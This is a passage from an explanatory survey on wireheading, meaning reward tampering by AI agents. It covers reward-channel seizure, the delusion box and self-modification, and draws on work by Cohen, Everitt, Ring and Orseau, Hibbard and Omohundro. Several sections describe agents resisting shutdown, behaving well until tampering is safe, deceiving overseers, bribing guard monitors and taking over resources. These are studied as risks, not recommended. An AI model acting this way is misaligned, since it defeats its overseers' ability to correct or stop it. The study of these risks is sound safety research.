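The model therefore predicts that a standard effect called blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then switches on a light together with the tone, and the same food follows. The animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no surprise left to learn from. In Redish's model, a drug always produces a surprise of at least D, so a light paired with a drug should gain value even when the tone already predicts the drug.

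In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested for blocking with cocaine in rats and found it. Rats that had already learned to associate one signal with cocaine learned less about a second signal added later, much as they would with food.

So cocaine, at least in that experiment, did not keep producing an error signal that learning couldn't cancel. This is direct evidence against the max in the formula. Drugs may still distort the learning signal in some weaker way, and the experiment did not test morphine. Redish kept the idea but gave it a smaller role. In 2008 he and two colleagues listed overvaluation by the habit system as just one of ten weak points in decision-making through which addiction could take hold.

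Ordinary wireheading, such as a cleaning robot taping over its sensor, is more like an unusually generous natural reward than like Redish's drug. If the robot receives a 1 at every step after taping the sensor, the value of the taped state climbs to about 6.3 after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and it can never pass 10. To produce the runaway growth in Redish's model, the robot would have to interfere with the calculation of δ itself.

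### Foreseeing the reward and being changed by it

"The agent would seize its reward channel for the same reason that people take morphine" can mean two quite different things.

One way an agent can start tampering is by foreseeing the reward. Without ever having tampered before, it predicts that tampering would bring more reward than doing its task, and it tampers for that reason. The model-based robot did this when it compared a reward of 9 for taping with 1.35 for cleaning. Such an agent has to be able to predict that tampering will raise its reward, and it has to choose its actions by predicted reward.

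A first dose may also change the agent. The agent might come across the reward by accident, without knowing what would happen, and the experience would alter its later choices. The model-free robot that taped over its sensor by accident would be an example.

Olds's rats show only the second. An experimenter implanted the electrode, and the rat received its first shock either from the experimenter or by stepping on the pedal by chance. It began to search the box for more only after that. In the maze, the rats' times fell from day to day even before they had received any current that day, but they had been stimulated on earlier days. The faster times could mean that the rats pictured the current at the far end, or just that running had become valuable to them.

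Rats that had stopped pressing the lever and gone to sleep when the current was turned off would immediately start again after one free shock. They don't seem to have made a considered judgement that more current would be worth having.

People are capable of both, which is why drug examples can be misleading. Someone who has never tried heroin can be sure it would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Tomasik (2014) explains such refusals with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give you any experience you wanted. In Tomasik's version, it would make you believe that you, your family and the whole world were perfectly happy. Most people wouldn't plug in, because their children and friends would still need them and the belief would be false. They judge the machine by what they care about now. If someone plugged them in anyway, they wouldn't object afterwards, because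 they would believe all was well.

A person might also correctly predict that heroin would feel good, but refuse it because they expect it would make them stop caring about their job.

An addict's behaviour is therefore poor evidence for what an agent would do before its first dose. An agent that would refuse a first dose may still be unsafe after an accidental one. Tomasik thinks simple reinforcement learners are mostly too limited to understand how to fake their rewards, but could stumble on something like a drug, as when a light-seeking robot presses itself against a bulb forever. An agent that plans could instead work out how to fake its rewards later, even if the "drug" was kept out of its reach during training.

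### Where machines differ

Pleasure is the most obvious difference. The robot's reward is a number in memory, and the update would work the same way whatever the number was called. Yampolskiy writes that he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and he warns against equating a machine that presses its own reward button with a person seeking pleasure. A machine without feelings can still wirehead, because the argument requires only that the reward control learning or choice. "Wanting" without "liking" suggests that even in animals, reward can do this with little pleasure involved.

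The comparison is less clear for tolerance. Drug users often need larger doses for the same effect as their bodies adapt, while Yampolskiy says that direct stimulation of pleasure centres doesn't produce tolerance. Olds's records fit that claim fairly well. Rats given strong currents for an hour a day kept pressing at the same rate for months. But rats stimulated in the forebrain slowed down when they had access to the pedal all day, and hunger and sex hormones changed how much some rats pressed. One castrated rat pressed readily for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but didn't press at all for 55 microamperes when it was low.

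The cleaning robot has none of this unless somebody builds it in. Its thousandth reward of 1 counts as much as its first. When the value of the taped state reaches 10, the update becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 and learning stops. The robot still has no better option and stays where it is, so this isn't tolerance or boredom, though it may look like it. Tomasik argues that reinforcement learners need something like boredom or diminishing returns to avoid getting stuck on a single source of reward. Evolution would favor these in animals, since a tenth meal in a row is worth less than the first.

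Tomasik notes that if a drug were common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution would also eventually favour individuals that didn't find it very rewarding. A robot has no such evolved protection against the roll of tape on the floor.

Finally, morphine affects the whole body. It makes people drowsy and slows their breathing, and a person who spends the day on it usually gets less done. Even the rat that pressed for 26 hours eventually had to sleep. Raising a number in a computer's memory has no such side effects. The robot's motors, battery and planning would work just as well after it taped the sensor, though it might have trouble steering with the lens covered. The image of the helpless addict is therefore no reason to expect a wireheaded machine to be harmless.

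## Why a reward maximiser would seize its reward channel, and what would follow

The case for expecting a capable machine to seize its reward channel rests on four premises:

1. The agent chooses whichever action it expects to bring the most reward, where reward means the number it actually receives.
2. Some action open to it controls the reward channel.
3. Honest work never pays as much as controlling the channel.
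4. The agent can find this out.

The first premise applies only to agents that aim at reward. Some researchers deny that training on reward usually produces such agents, and if they are right, the argument applies to fewer systems than it seems to. For an agent that does aim at reward, much of the rest of the argument follows by arithmetic.

### The dominance result

Africa and Ting give a short proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Their agent can't see the true state of the world. It receives an observation, and its reward depends on that observation alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Task-focused actions change the observation only by changing the world, as vacuuming lowers the dirt reading by removing dirt. There is also a tampering action, which changes the observation directly. They assume three things:

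- Tampering always brings the maximum reward of 1.
- A task-focused action brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
- The agent can tamper in any state.

An agent that tampers at every step receives a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The maximum reward is 1, so no policy can achieve a higher return from any state.

Now compare the two kinds of action at a single step, supposing that the agent does the best thing from then on:

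value of tampering = 1 + γ/(1 − γ)

value of a task-focused action ≤ r + γ/(1 − γ)

The last terms cancel, leaving tampering ahead by at least 1 − r. This margin is positive at any discount rate, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward does better by tampering.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an honest reward of 0.8 per step, tampering immediately gives a return of 10. Working honestly for one step and then tampering gives 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, only 0.2 less. Working honestly forever gives 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

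The proof ignores any reward the agent loses in gaining control. Suppose one act of tampering secures the channel permanently, but the agent loses c reward once, at the start. Tampering is then worth 10 − c, which is more than honest work is worth if c is below 2. In general the threshold is (1 − r)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 it rises to 20, because the agent gives more weight to later rewards. If γ stays at 0.9 but honest work already yields 0.99 per step, the threshold falls to 0.1.

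Delay also lowers the value of tampering. If a robot with γ = 0.9 earns nothing while it fetches the tape, it still gains by tampering when the errand takes two steps, which leaves a value of 8.1, but not when it takes three, which leaves 7.29. With γ = 0.99, the errand can take up to 22 steps. Effort itself doesn't count in this calculation, so a long and difficult plan is no worse than an easy one unless the agent loses reward along the way or the reward function penalises energy use.

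The second assumption fails for a robot whose floor stays spotless, since it already receives 1 at every step. Real floors get dirty again, so a robot that only cleans will usually earn less than the maximum. The third assumption is much stronger than it looks, because if the agent can tamper successfully in every state, no owner ever peels off the tape or pulls the plug. The proof therefore covers an agent that nobody can stop, which has no reason to defend its control of the reward.

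The proof also concerns the best policy, which a learning agent may never find. Metoyer observes that most work on the subject shows that exploiting the channel is optimal under the reward in question, but not whether agents will find the exploit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent becomes more likely to discover how to reprogram itself as its general intelligence increases. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much intelligence an agent would need.

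### What the reward stands for

An agent could find the exploit by accident or by working out what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would work this out, even if its designers had measured exactly the right thing.

To set aside the problem of badly chosen rewards, they imagine a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward.

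The agent's rewards so far fit two models equally well. In the distal model (far from the agent), reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model (near the agent), it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit because the two numbers have always matched. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen notes that there are similar models, such as one in which reward is whatever number travels down a particular wire.

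The agent can tell the first two models apart with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera. The camera records 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, so the distal model's prediction of 0.6 was wrong. From then on, the agent will plan to keep a high number in front of the camera.

More feedback from people wouldn't rule out the proximal model. One of the interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent, perhaps through a button that people press whenever the paper is in the way. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which fits the new evidence and gives the agent the button to control as well.

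The same goes for any other explanation people might offer, because the agent receives it as just another observation. The agent can always conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

An agent that settles on the proximal model is right about its own design, because its learning algorithm does receive the camera's number. The distal model describes what the designers hoped for, and it is accurate only while nothing comes between the box and the camera. For this reason Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have solved the problem.

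Whether the paper test is worth running depends on how much the agent could gain from it. Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and the honest reward is 0.8 per step. If the proximal model is right, the agent can receive 1 at every step from then on, for a total discounted reward 2 higher than honest work would give. If the distal model is right, the agent loses at most 0.8 by running the test. The test is therefore worth running if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 29%. The threshold falls to about 4% for an agent with γ = 0.99 and rises to 80% for one that counts only the next reward.

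### Six assumptions

The full argument, which ends in catastrophe for humanity, depends on six assumptions. In Cohen's account they are roughly these:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
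4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, there is probably some way for it to gain the power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

Critics have mostly disputed the claim that an advanced agent would pursue reward. They accept that it might understand exactly where its reward comes from, but a person can also know what heroin does and leave it alone. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what raises the score, and then do that. He doubts that anything could become far better than people at collecting reward without trying to. The example shows that some tasks require an agent to treat feedback as evidence about its goal, but it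 is less clear that an agent trained this way would rather have the feedback than win the game.

Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It is deliberately pessimistic and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption, unless designers make a special effort to prevent this.

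The third depends on the agent's surroundings, and Cohen thinks it would fail for a program that only plays chess. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model containing the Earth, a computer and a simulated game whose result the computer evaluates, so the program would take the simple model for granted. It would also struggle to test the complex model, since it could affect the outside world only through its choice of moves. But an agent that does general work in the world already needs a detailed understanding of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen allows that tricks like the button might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to consider, and would like to see research on this.

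The fourth assumption fails for a short-sighted agent, because even a brief experiment takes up much of the time it cares about. Cohen thinks the assumption very likely holds for agents that plan far ahead, since a highly intelligent agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

The last two assumptions take the argument from tampering to catastrophe. If the fifth were false, the agent might still prefer a fortified camera but would have no way to get one. Cohen also doubts that the argument works for agents that are only somewhat advanced. People would switch off an agent that visibly misbehaved without first taking over, so misbehaving would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the work of Cohen and colleagues as a "limiting-case analysis", which seems right. The argument is a reason to worry about where increasing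 capability leads, but it helps little in predicting what a moderately capable agent would do.

### The Lebowski theorem

One prediction is that an agent would do little after seizing its reward channel. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that a superintelligent machine won't take on any job harder than tampering with its own reward. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

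Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. Bach's version would see how much work this involved and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* has a similar idea: a dim machine does what it is told, while a clever one first considers whether it would be easier to get out of the task.

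A constant reward gives an agent no basis for choosing between actions. If the cleaning robot rewrites its reward function to return 1 in every situation, then vacuuming, spinning in circles and driving down the stairs are all worth 10, and a planner that compares them finds a tie. A model-free robot would reach the same point more slowly, as each update moved its estimates for the states it visits towards 10. "Aimless" might describe the result better than "inert", because a tie permits any action. If the robot also values being switched off at 10, it has no reason to resist a person who comes to reset it.

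The word "harder" weakens Bach's version because it implies that the agent would want to avoid difficulty, when a reward maximiser avoids difficulty only if it reduces its reward. Cohen makes a similar point about energy. People feel that using up energy is bad, but it isn't clear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent.

The joke also blurs the difference between a number the agent receives and a fact about the world. Towards Data Science's *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with a paperclip maximiser whose reward depends on the number of paperclips in the universe. If the agent scored its plans by the actual number of paperclips, it would gain nothing by altering a counter. But if it could count paperclips only through its sensors, it might still be vulnerable to a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent set its own observations.

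Aimlessness would not be much of a safeguard in practice either. A developer whose robot stopped working would presumably close the loophole and start again. After enough rounds, the only loopholes left would be those that are hard to find or notice.

### Defending the channel

The other prediction is that an agent would try to keep what it had gained. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and uses the command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it only needs to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

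They prove that this modification is optimal for what they call a hedonistic agent, which scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If that function always returns 1, the total reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − γ). They class this example as self-modification because they reserve "wireheading" for interference with evidence or reward coming from outside. In the worst case they foresee, the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards. In a more benign case they mention, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open the exact conditions that lead to each.

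One of Cohen's interviewers raised something close to the Lebowski objection, asking why an agent clever enough to build a defence against comets wouldn't just edit its own code. Cohen replied that it would have to do both, because setting a memory cell to the maximum gains the agent little if people notice and shut the computer down the next day. An agent maximising long-term reward would therefore also need to prevent the shutdown.

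Ten years before Cohen and colleagues' paper, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) included a brief guess that the theoretical agent AIXI would probably not "take drugs" by hacking its reward system, because doing so would kill it and leave it with little reward in the long run. This reasoning counts only against tampering that gets the agent killed, and would favour tampering that keeps it running.

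The agent also could never make the camera completely safe, so it would never finish defending it. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that it could always use more energy to reduce the chance of asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans damaging the camera. It would try to spend all the usable energy on Earth on fortifying the camera, leaving none for people to live on.

Cohen accepts that an agent could take control even if it believed the distal model, to make sure the world stayed good and the number on the box stayed high. It would have less reason to do so if an ordinary person reported their satisfaction instead of a magic box, because that person might be unhappy about the takeover.

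### Which outcome to expect

How much an agent would give up to defend its channel depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the robot has taped over its sensor and receives 1 at every step. After each step there is a 1% chance that somebody stops this, and the robot then receives nothing from that point on. With discount factor γ, the value of its position is V = 1 + γ × 0.99 × V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

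| Discount rate γ | Value with no risk | Value with a 1% risk per step | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

With γ = 0.9, perfect protection is worth less than one step's reward, so the robot would have little reason to hide the tape. With γ = 0.999, protection is worth about ten times all the reward the robot can expect without it. Even if the risk were 1 in 10,000 per step, removing it would be worth about 91 steps' reward.

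The agent must also be able to foresee the loss. A model-free robot that has taped its sensor by accident doesn't expect its owner to peel off the tape. If this happens often, the robot may learn by trial and error to stay away from the owner. It can't learn this way from a permanent shutdown, because it receives no further updates. An agent that models the world but not its own place in it might not realise that a plan would wreck the computer it runs on, and could destroy itself while predicting high reward.

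**The range of the reward** also affects how being switched off compares with staying on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to a state in which the reward is always 0. That is the lowest possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the highest if they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, the paper shows that an idealised agent that knows its environment will seek death.

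Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the choices of a robot that runs for ever, but it can change those of a robot that can be switched off. On the −1 to 0 scale, a robot that has seized its channel receives 0 for ever, just as it would if it were off, so it has no incentive to resist being switched off. This is hardly a practical solution, though, because a robot that has not seized its channel and earns −0.2 per step would have a value of −2 and would do better to switch itself off straight away.

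An upper limit on the signal doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop pursuing reward once it receives the maximum at every step, because it can still try to make the maximum last. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent acting to raise its chance of keeping the maximum for a million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. Without a limit, the agent could also gain by making the number larger, and might seek more hardware to store it.

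Finally, what the agent does after tampering depends on whether it can still compare plans. A robot that tapes over its lens hasn't changed its planner, so it can still distinguish a future in which the tape stays on from one in which the owner removes it, and it has a reason to prefer the first. A robot that replaces the function it uses to evaluate plans may lose that distinction, because the new function gives both futures the same score.

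Even then, a far-sighted robot may have set up defences before making the change. It could predict that its rewards would stop if somebody repaired it, and write a separate program to keep people away. It has a reason to do this if, before the change, it counts only the rewards it will receive while running, but not if it already gives the maximum score to every future, including those in which it is off. Cohen expects a capable agent to avoid risky changes to its own computer in any case, because once its reward is almost certain, an untried operation could only put that reward at risk.

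### Waiting for a safe moment

An agent that expects people to intervene may have a reason to behave well at first. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it would have to wait to tamper until it had a workable plan for taking over, because people would shut it down if they found out. The prospect of tampering later would already give it reasons to preserve itself and deceive people.

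The earlier figures show how this could work. Suppose that tampering today carries a 50% risk of immediate shutdown, so that it is worth 5, less than the 8 from honest work. But suppose the agent predicts that the risk will fall to 1% in five steps. Working honestly until then and tampering afterwards is worth about 9.1, more than either tampering now or always working honestly. For those five steps, the agent behaves exactly like one that will never tamper. Observers can therefore learn little from good behaviour if the agent predicts that tampering is too risky for now.

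Cohen is sceptical that other machines could keep watch over an advanced agent, because guards that are also reward maximisers would have the same incentive. The agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them for ever, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. He also expects two equally powerful agents to cooperate, since a defence against comets would protect both of their reward channels. He thinks giving them directly opposed goals, so that one receives a reward of 1 only when the other receives 0, would be unstable, because people would be relying on neither ever gaining an advantage.

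The argument about guards is weaker than the one about equals, because two equally powerful agents can each punish the other for breaking a deal, while a guard that steps aside can no longer punish the advanced agent. A guard clever enough to understand the offer might see that the advanced agent would then have little reason to keep its promise.

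## Agents with an explicit utility function

The argument that an agent would seize its reward channel applies to agents that maximize reward. An agent with an explicit utility function scores its plans by that function instead, and may receive no reward. Several researchers have concluded that a capable agent of this kind would not tamper with its own machinery. Whether they are right depends on what the function takes as input and how the agent judges changes to itself.

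### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. Everything their agent observes passes through an imaginary device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action and a short program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The box represents any means an agent might have of controlling its own inputs, such as putting tape on a lens.

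Ring and Orseau consider four agents with AIXI's unlimited computing power. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-learning agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Before doing this, it has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it brings 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), assuming the agent would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), or about 83% if r is 0.8. It can become as confident as it needs to be by exploring.

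The goal-seeking agent has a goal written by its designer instead of a reward signal. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the goal is two clean sensor readings in a row, and a robot needs 12 steps to get them by vacuuming but only two with the box. Vacuuming is worth 1/2¹², and trying the box is worth P/2², where P is the probability the robot assigns to the box being real. The box is the better choice even if P is only 0.1%. An explicit goal defined over observations is therefore no safer than a reward signal.

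The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It therefore programs the box to show an endless row of zeros, which is easier to predict than the real world. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent would discover the box long before it learned to predict everything else, because the hypothesis that the box exists is much less detailed than a full description of the world.

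Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box. It values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible. Because it writes the box's program itself, it can't learn anything from the output about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. However, most owners want an agent to do something other than gain knowledge, such as clean a floor.

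With the box, the reward learner only has to fake the part of its observation that contains the reward, so it can still see the world around it. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this is more like human drug use.

Blindness becomes dangerous if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In one simplified case, the only other program the agent could turn into is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reward learner would then behave exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. For a goal-seeker, using the box would conflict with watching for danger, so it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are informal arguments rather than complete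 proofs.

### Scoring the state of the world

One response is to define utility over the world that the agent infers from its observations, as Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then works out how likely each possible state of the world is and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

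Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the world's hidden states. The sum runs over all z.

Hibbard gives the everyday example of two or more dogs that are out of sight and silent. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and this inferred state is what matters to him. Watching a film would change what he sees, but he would use it to update his picture of a make-believe world and leave his beliefs about the dogs unchanged.

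The simpler of Hibbard's two formal examples contains a variable that is true or false. The variable takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent observes this value correctly unless it turns on a delusion box and chooses the observation itself. At each step, the agent guesses the variable's next value, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

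The agent first has to learn that the lamp and the reading are different things. It can do this by overriding the reading for a step or two just after the lamp changes. When it stops, the reading returns to its value from before the override, so something other than the reading must have kept that value.

With the box off, the agent can predict the lamp on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it can't see the lamp and has to guess, which gives an average of 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off. If its utility depended on matching the reading instead of the lamp, it could set the reading to agree with every guess and average 1.

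The calculation works because the history includes the agent's actions. The agent knows that it turned on the box, so it knows the faked reading is not evidence about the lamp. Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argues that an agent that tampers with its sensors leaves evidence in its own history, and that a well-designed utility function would then treat the sensors' readings as unreliable.

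Similarly, a cleaning robot that scores plans by grams of dust learns about dust only through its sensor. But that gives it a reason to keep the lens clear, because it will clean badly if it can't see.

This reason disappears if the agent has nothing left to learn. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, so its utility function would give them no extra value. The agent would also gain nothing from the box, so it would be indifferent to using it. Hibbard also admits that two examples do not prove that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

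*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a more general condition. It divides each state of the world into the delusion, meaning what the agent has done to its sensors, and the inner state, which is everything else. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion doesn't affect the value the agent calculates for a plan, so the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If the condition holds only approximately, so that delusion can change the utility of any state by at most 0.01, then delusion can change the value of a plan by at most 0.01.

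Defining a utility function over states of the world doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent's sensor is part of the world. "The number my sensor reports" describes the state of the world just as "the grams of dust on the floor" does, and an agent that maximises that number will tape over the lens. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function of this kind to demonstrate the problem.

### A pill that makes everything feel perfect

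A robot that has no reason to tape over its lens might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him more likely to kill them.

Suppose instead that the pill makes any outcome feel perfect. For the cleaning robot, this would be a software patch that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the robot refuses the patch, it will keep cleaning and score 0.8 per step by its current function, or 8 in total with γ = 0.9. If it accepts, it will have no reason to clean, and the floor will be worth only 0.1 per step by its current function, or 1 in total.

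Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would evaluate this offer differently:

| Agent | Function it uses to score the future | What it expects to do after the pill | Value of refusing | Value of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each moment | Makes no difference | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Clean as before | 8 | 8 |
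| Realistic | Its current one | Stop cleaning | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot takes the pill for the same reason that the chess program described earlier replaced its own utility function. The ignorant robot judges outcomes by its current utility function, but it doesn't realise that changing its goals will change what it does. It therefore sees no difference between taking the pill and refusing it, and could just as easily damage its own circuits. The realistic robot predicts that the pill would leave the floor dirty, scores that outcome by its current utility function, and refuses.

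Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

The proof that realistic agents are safe works one step at a time. Suppose the robot is choosing which version of itself will act next. If a version would do worse than the present one in a situation that might actually arise, the robot foresees this and gives that version a lower score. It therefore picks a version that does as well as possible by the original utility function, and each later version chooses its successor in the same way.

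Hibbard had already proved that an agent will never modify itself if it requires a definite improvement to do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, since the requirement stops them from modifying themselves when changing and not changing are tied. Their own result, which doesn't need this requirement, is that a realistic agent will make only essentially harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

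The "only if" half of the conclusion is less well supported. The paper proves that hedonistic and ignorant agents can perform arbitrarily badly, which rules out two natural alternatives but not every possible design. The proofs also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do.

The theorem also does not cover interference outside the agent. The paper notes that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. A robot whose current utility function is "the reward I receive" will refuse the pill but still tape over its lens.

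In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler explains that an explicit utility function protects against wireheading only if the agent judges changes to its goals by its current goals and those goals represent what the designer wants the agent to bring about. Tyler considers the second requirement the harder one.

Meeting the first requirement has a drawback. If the owner made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic robot will resist the correction as it resists the pill, because the corrected robot would do worse by the mistaken function. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. Agents that learn their utility function from reward may switch off their own learning for the same reason, so they need a different design.

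### Counterfeit utility

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. His examples include a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could increase the count without playing, which Yampolskiy compares to forging money. But if its utility function refers to actual wins, it can simulate a version of itself that does this and find that this version does not win more games. It would then work to prevent the change.

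In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk on the same subject, Omohundro (2009) says that whether a machine wireheads depends entirely on how the designer writes the utility function. If the function is defined as the size of a number in memory, the machine has a strong incentive to increase that number directly.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, shows what can happen when an explicit goal has no such protection. It could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had stopped working. It had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and the easiest way to make no errors was to do nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed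 them.

Lenat's solution was to separate the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy thinks this is likely to work for systems below human level, but he expects a superintelligent system to break through the barrier or get somebody else to do it. Omohundro has the same worry about giving a machine an aversion to editing itself, since the machine could build another one to do the editing.

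Omohundro also describes three situations in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

- The function might refer to itself. If an agent values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero, it should set the function to zero.
- Storing the function might take up a lot of memory, so the agent could delete parts that it never expects to use.
- The agent might want to deter an enemy. If it gives itself a real desire for revenge, even at great cost, and shows this to the enemy, its threats become credible.

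The last of these is the most realistic, because an agent could adopt the desire for revenge to serve its current goals. It would be a realistic agent in the sense above and still end up with different goals. Haggstrom (2020) describes a later paper, written with James Miller and Yampolskiy, on how dealings with other agents complicate the theory that machines preserve their goals.

Omohundro expects this protection to develop even in systems that start without a clear utility function. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it could drive in circles forever. A system that can improve itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would end up with a single, explicit utility function to protect.

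Humans are a possible counterexample. *AI prediction case study 5* observes that people aren't expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational. An artificial system that can rewrite its code has more opportunity to do this than a person, but the human example is a good reason not to assume that every capable system will develop the protection by itself.

### Is one per cent error too much?

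Yampolskiy concludes in his survey that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving optimisers above a certain level of ability, though he acknowledges that a consensus had formed around the view that sufficiently advanced machines would choose not to wirehead.

Yampolskiy's main objection is that the agent can't know exactly what the pill will do. Gandhi knows its effects in the story, but a real agent would have to predict them for a very complicated system, possibly far into the future. He argues that even an agent that judged changes to itself correctly 99% of the time, which would be superhuman, would not be safe. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so it would go astray as soon as it was turned on.

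This overstates the case, because very few of those decisions would be about self-modification. An agent can also refuse any change it doesn't fully understand, and not every mistake would damage its goals. But small risks still add up for an agent that improves itself many times. If each change carries an independent 1% risk of corrupting its goals, the chance that they survive 100 changes is only about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 changes, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The theorem on realistic agents doesn't cover this risk, because it assumes that the agents make no such errors.

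Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and could then swap its goal for an easier one. This objection is much weaker. A realistic agent might agree that it is a machine for fulfilling goals, but it would still judge the swap by its current utility function, which assigns no value to fulfilling other goals.

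Human drug use seems to conflict with the claim that intelligent agents refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy argues that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, and that those strongly committed to a cause are less likely to wirehead. He cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. This is weak support, because people try drugs for many reasons, but it does suggest that intelligence alone offers little protection, which matters for agents whose goals emerge from learning.

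### When one part outgrows the rest

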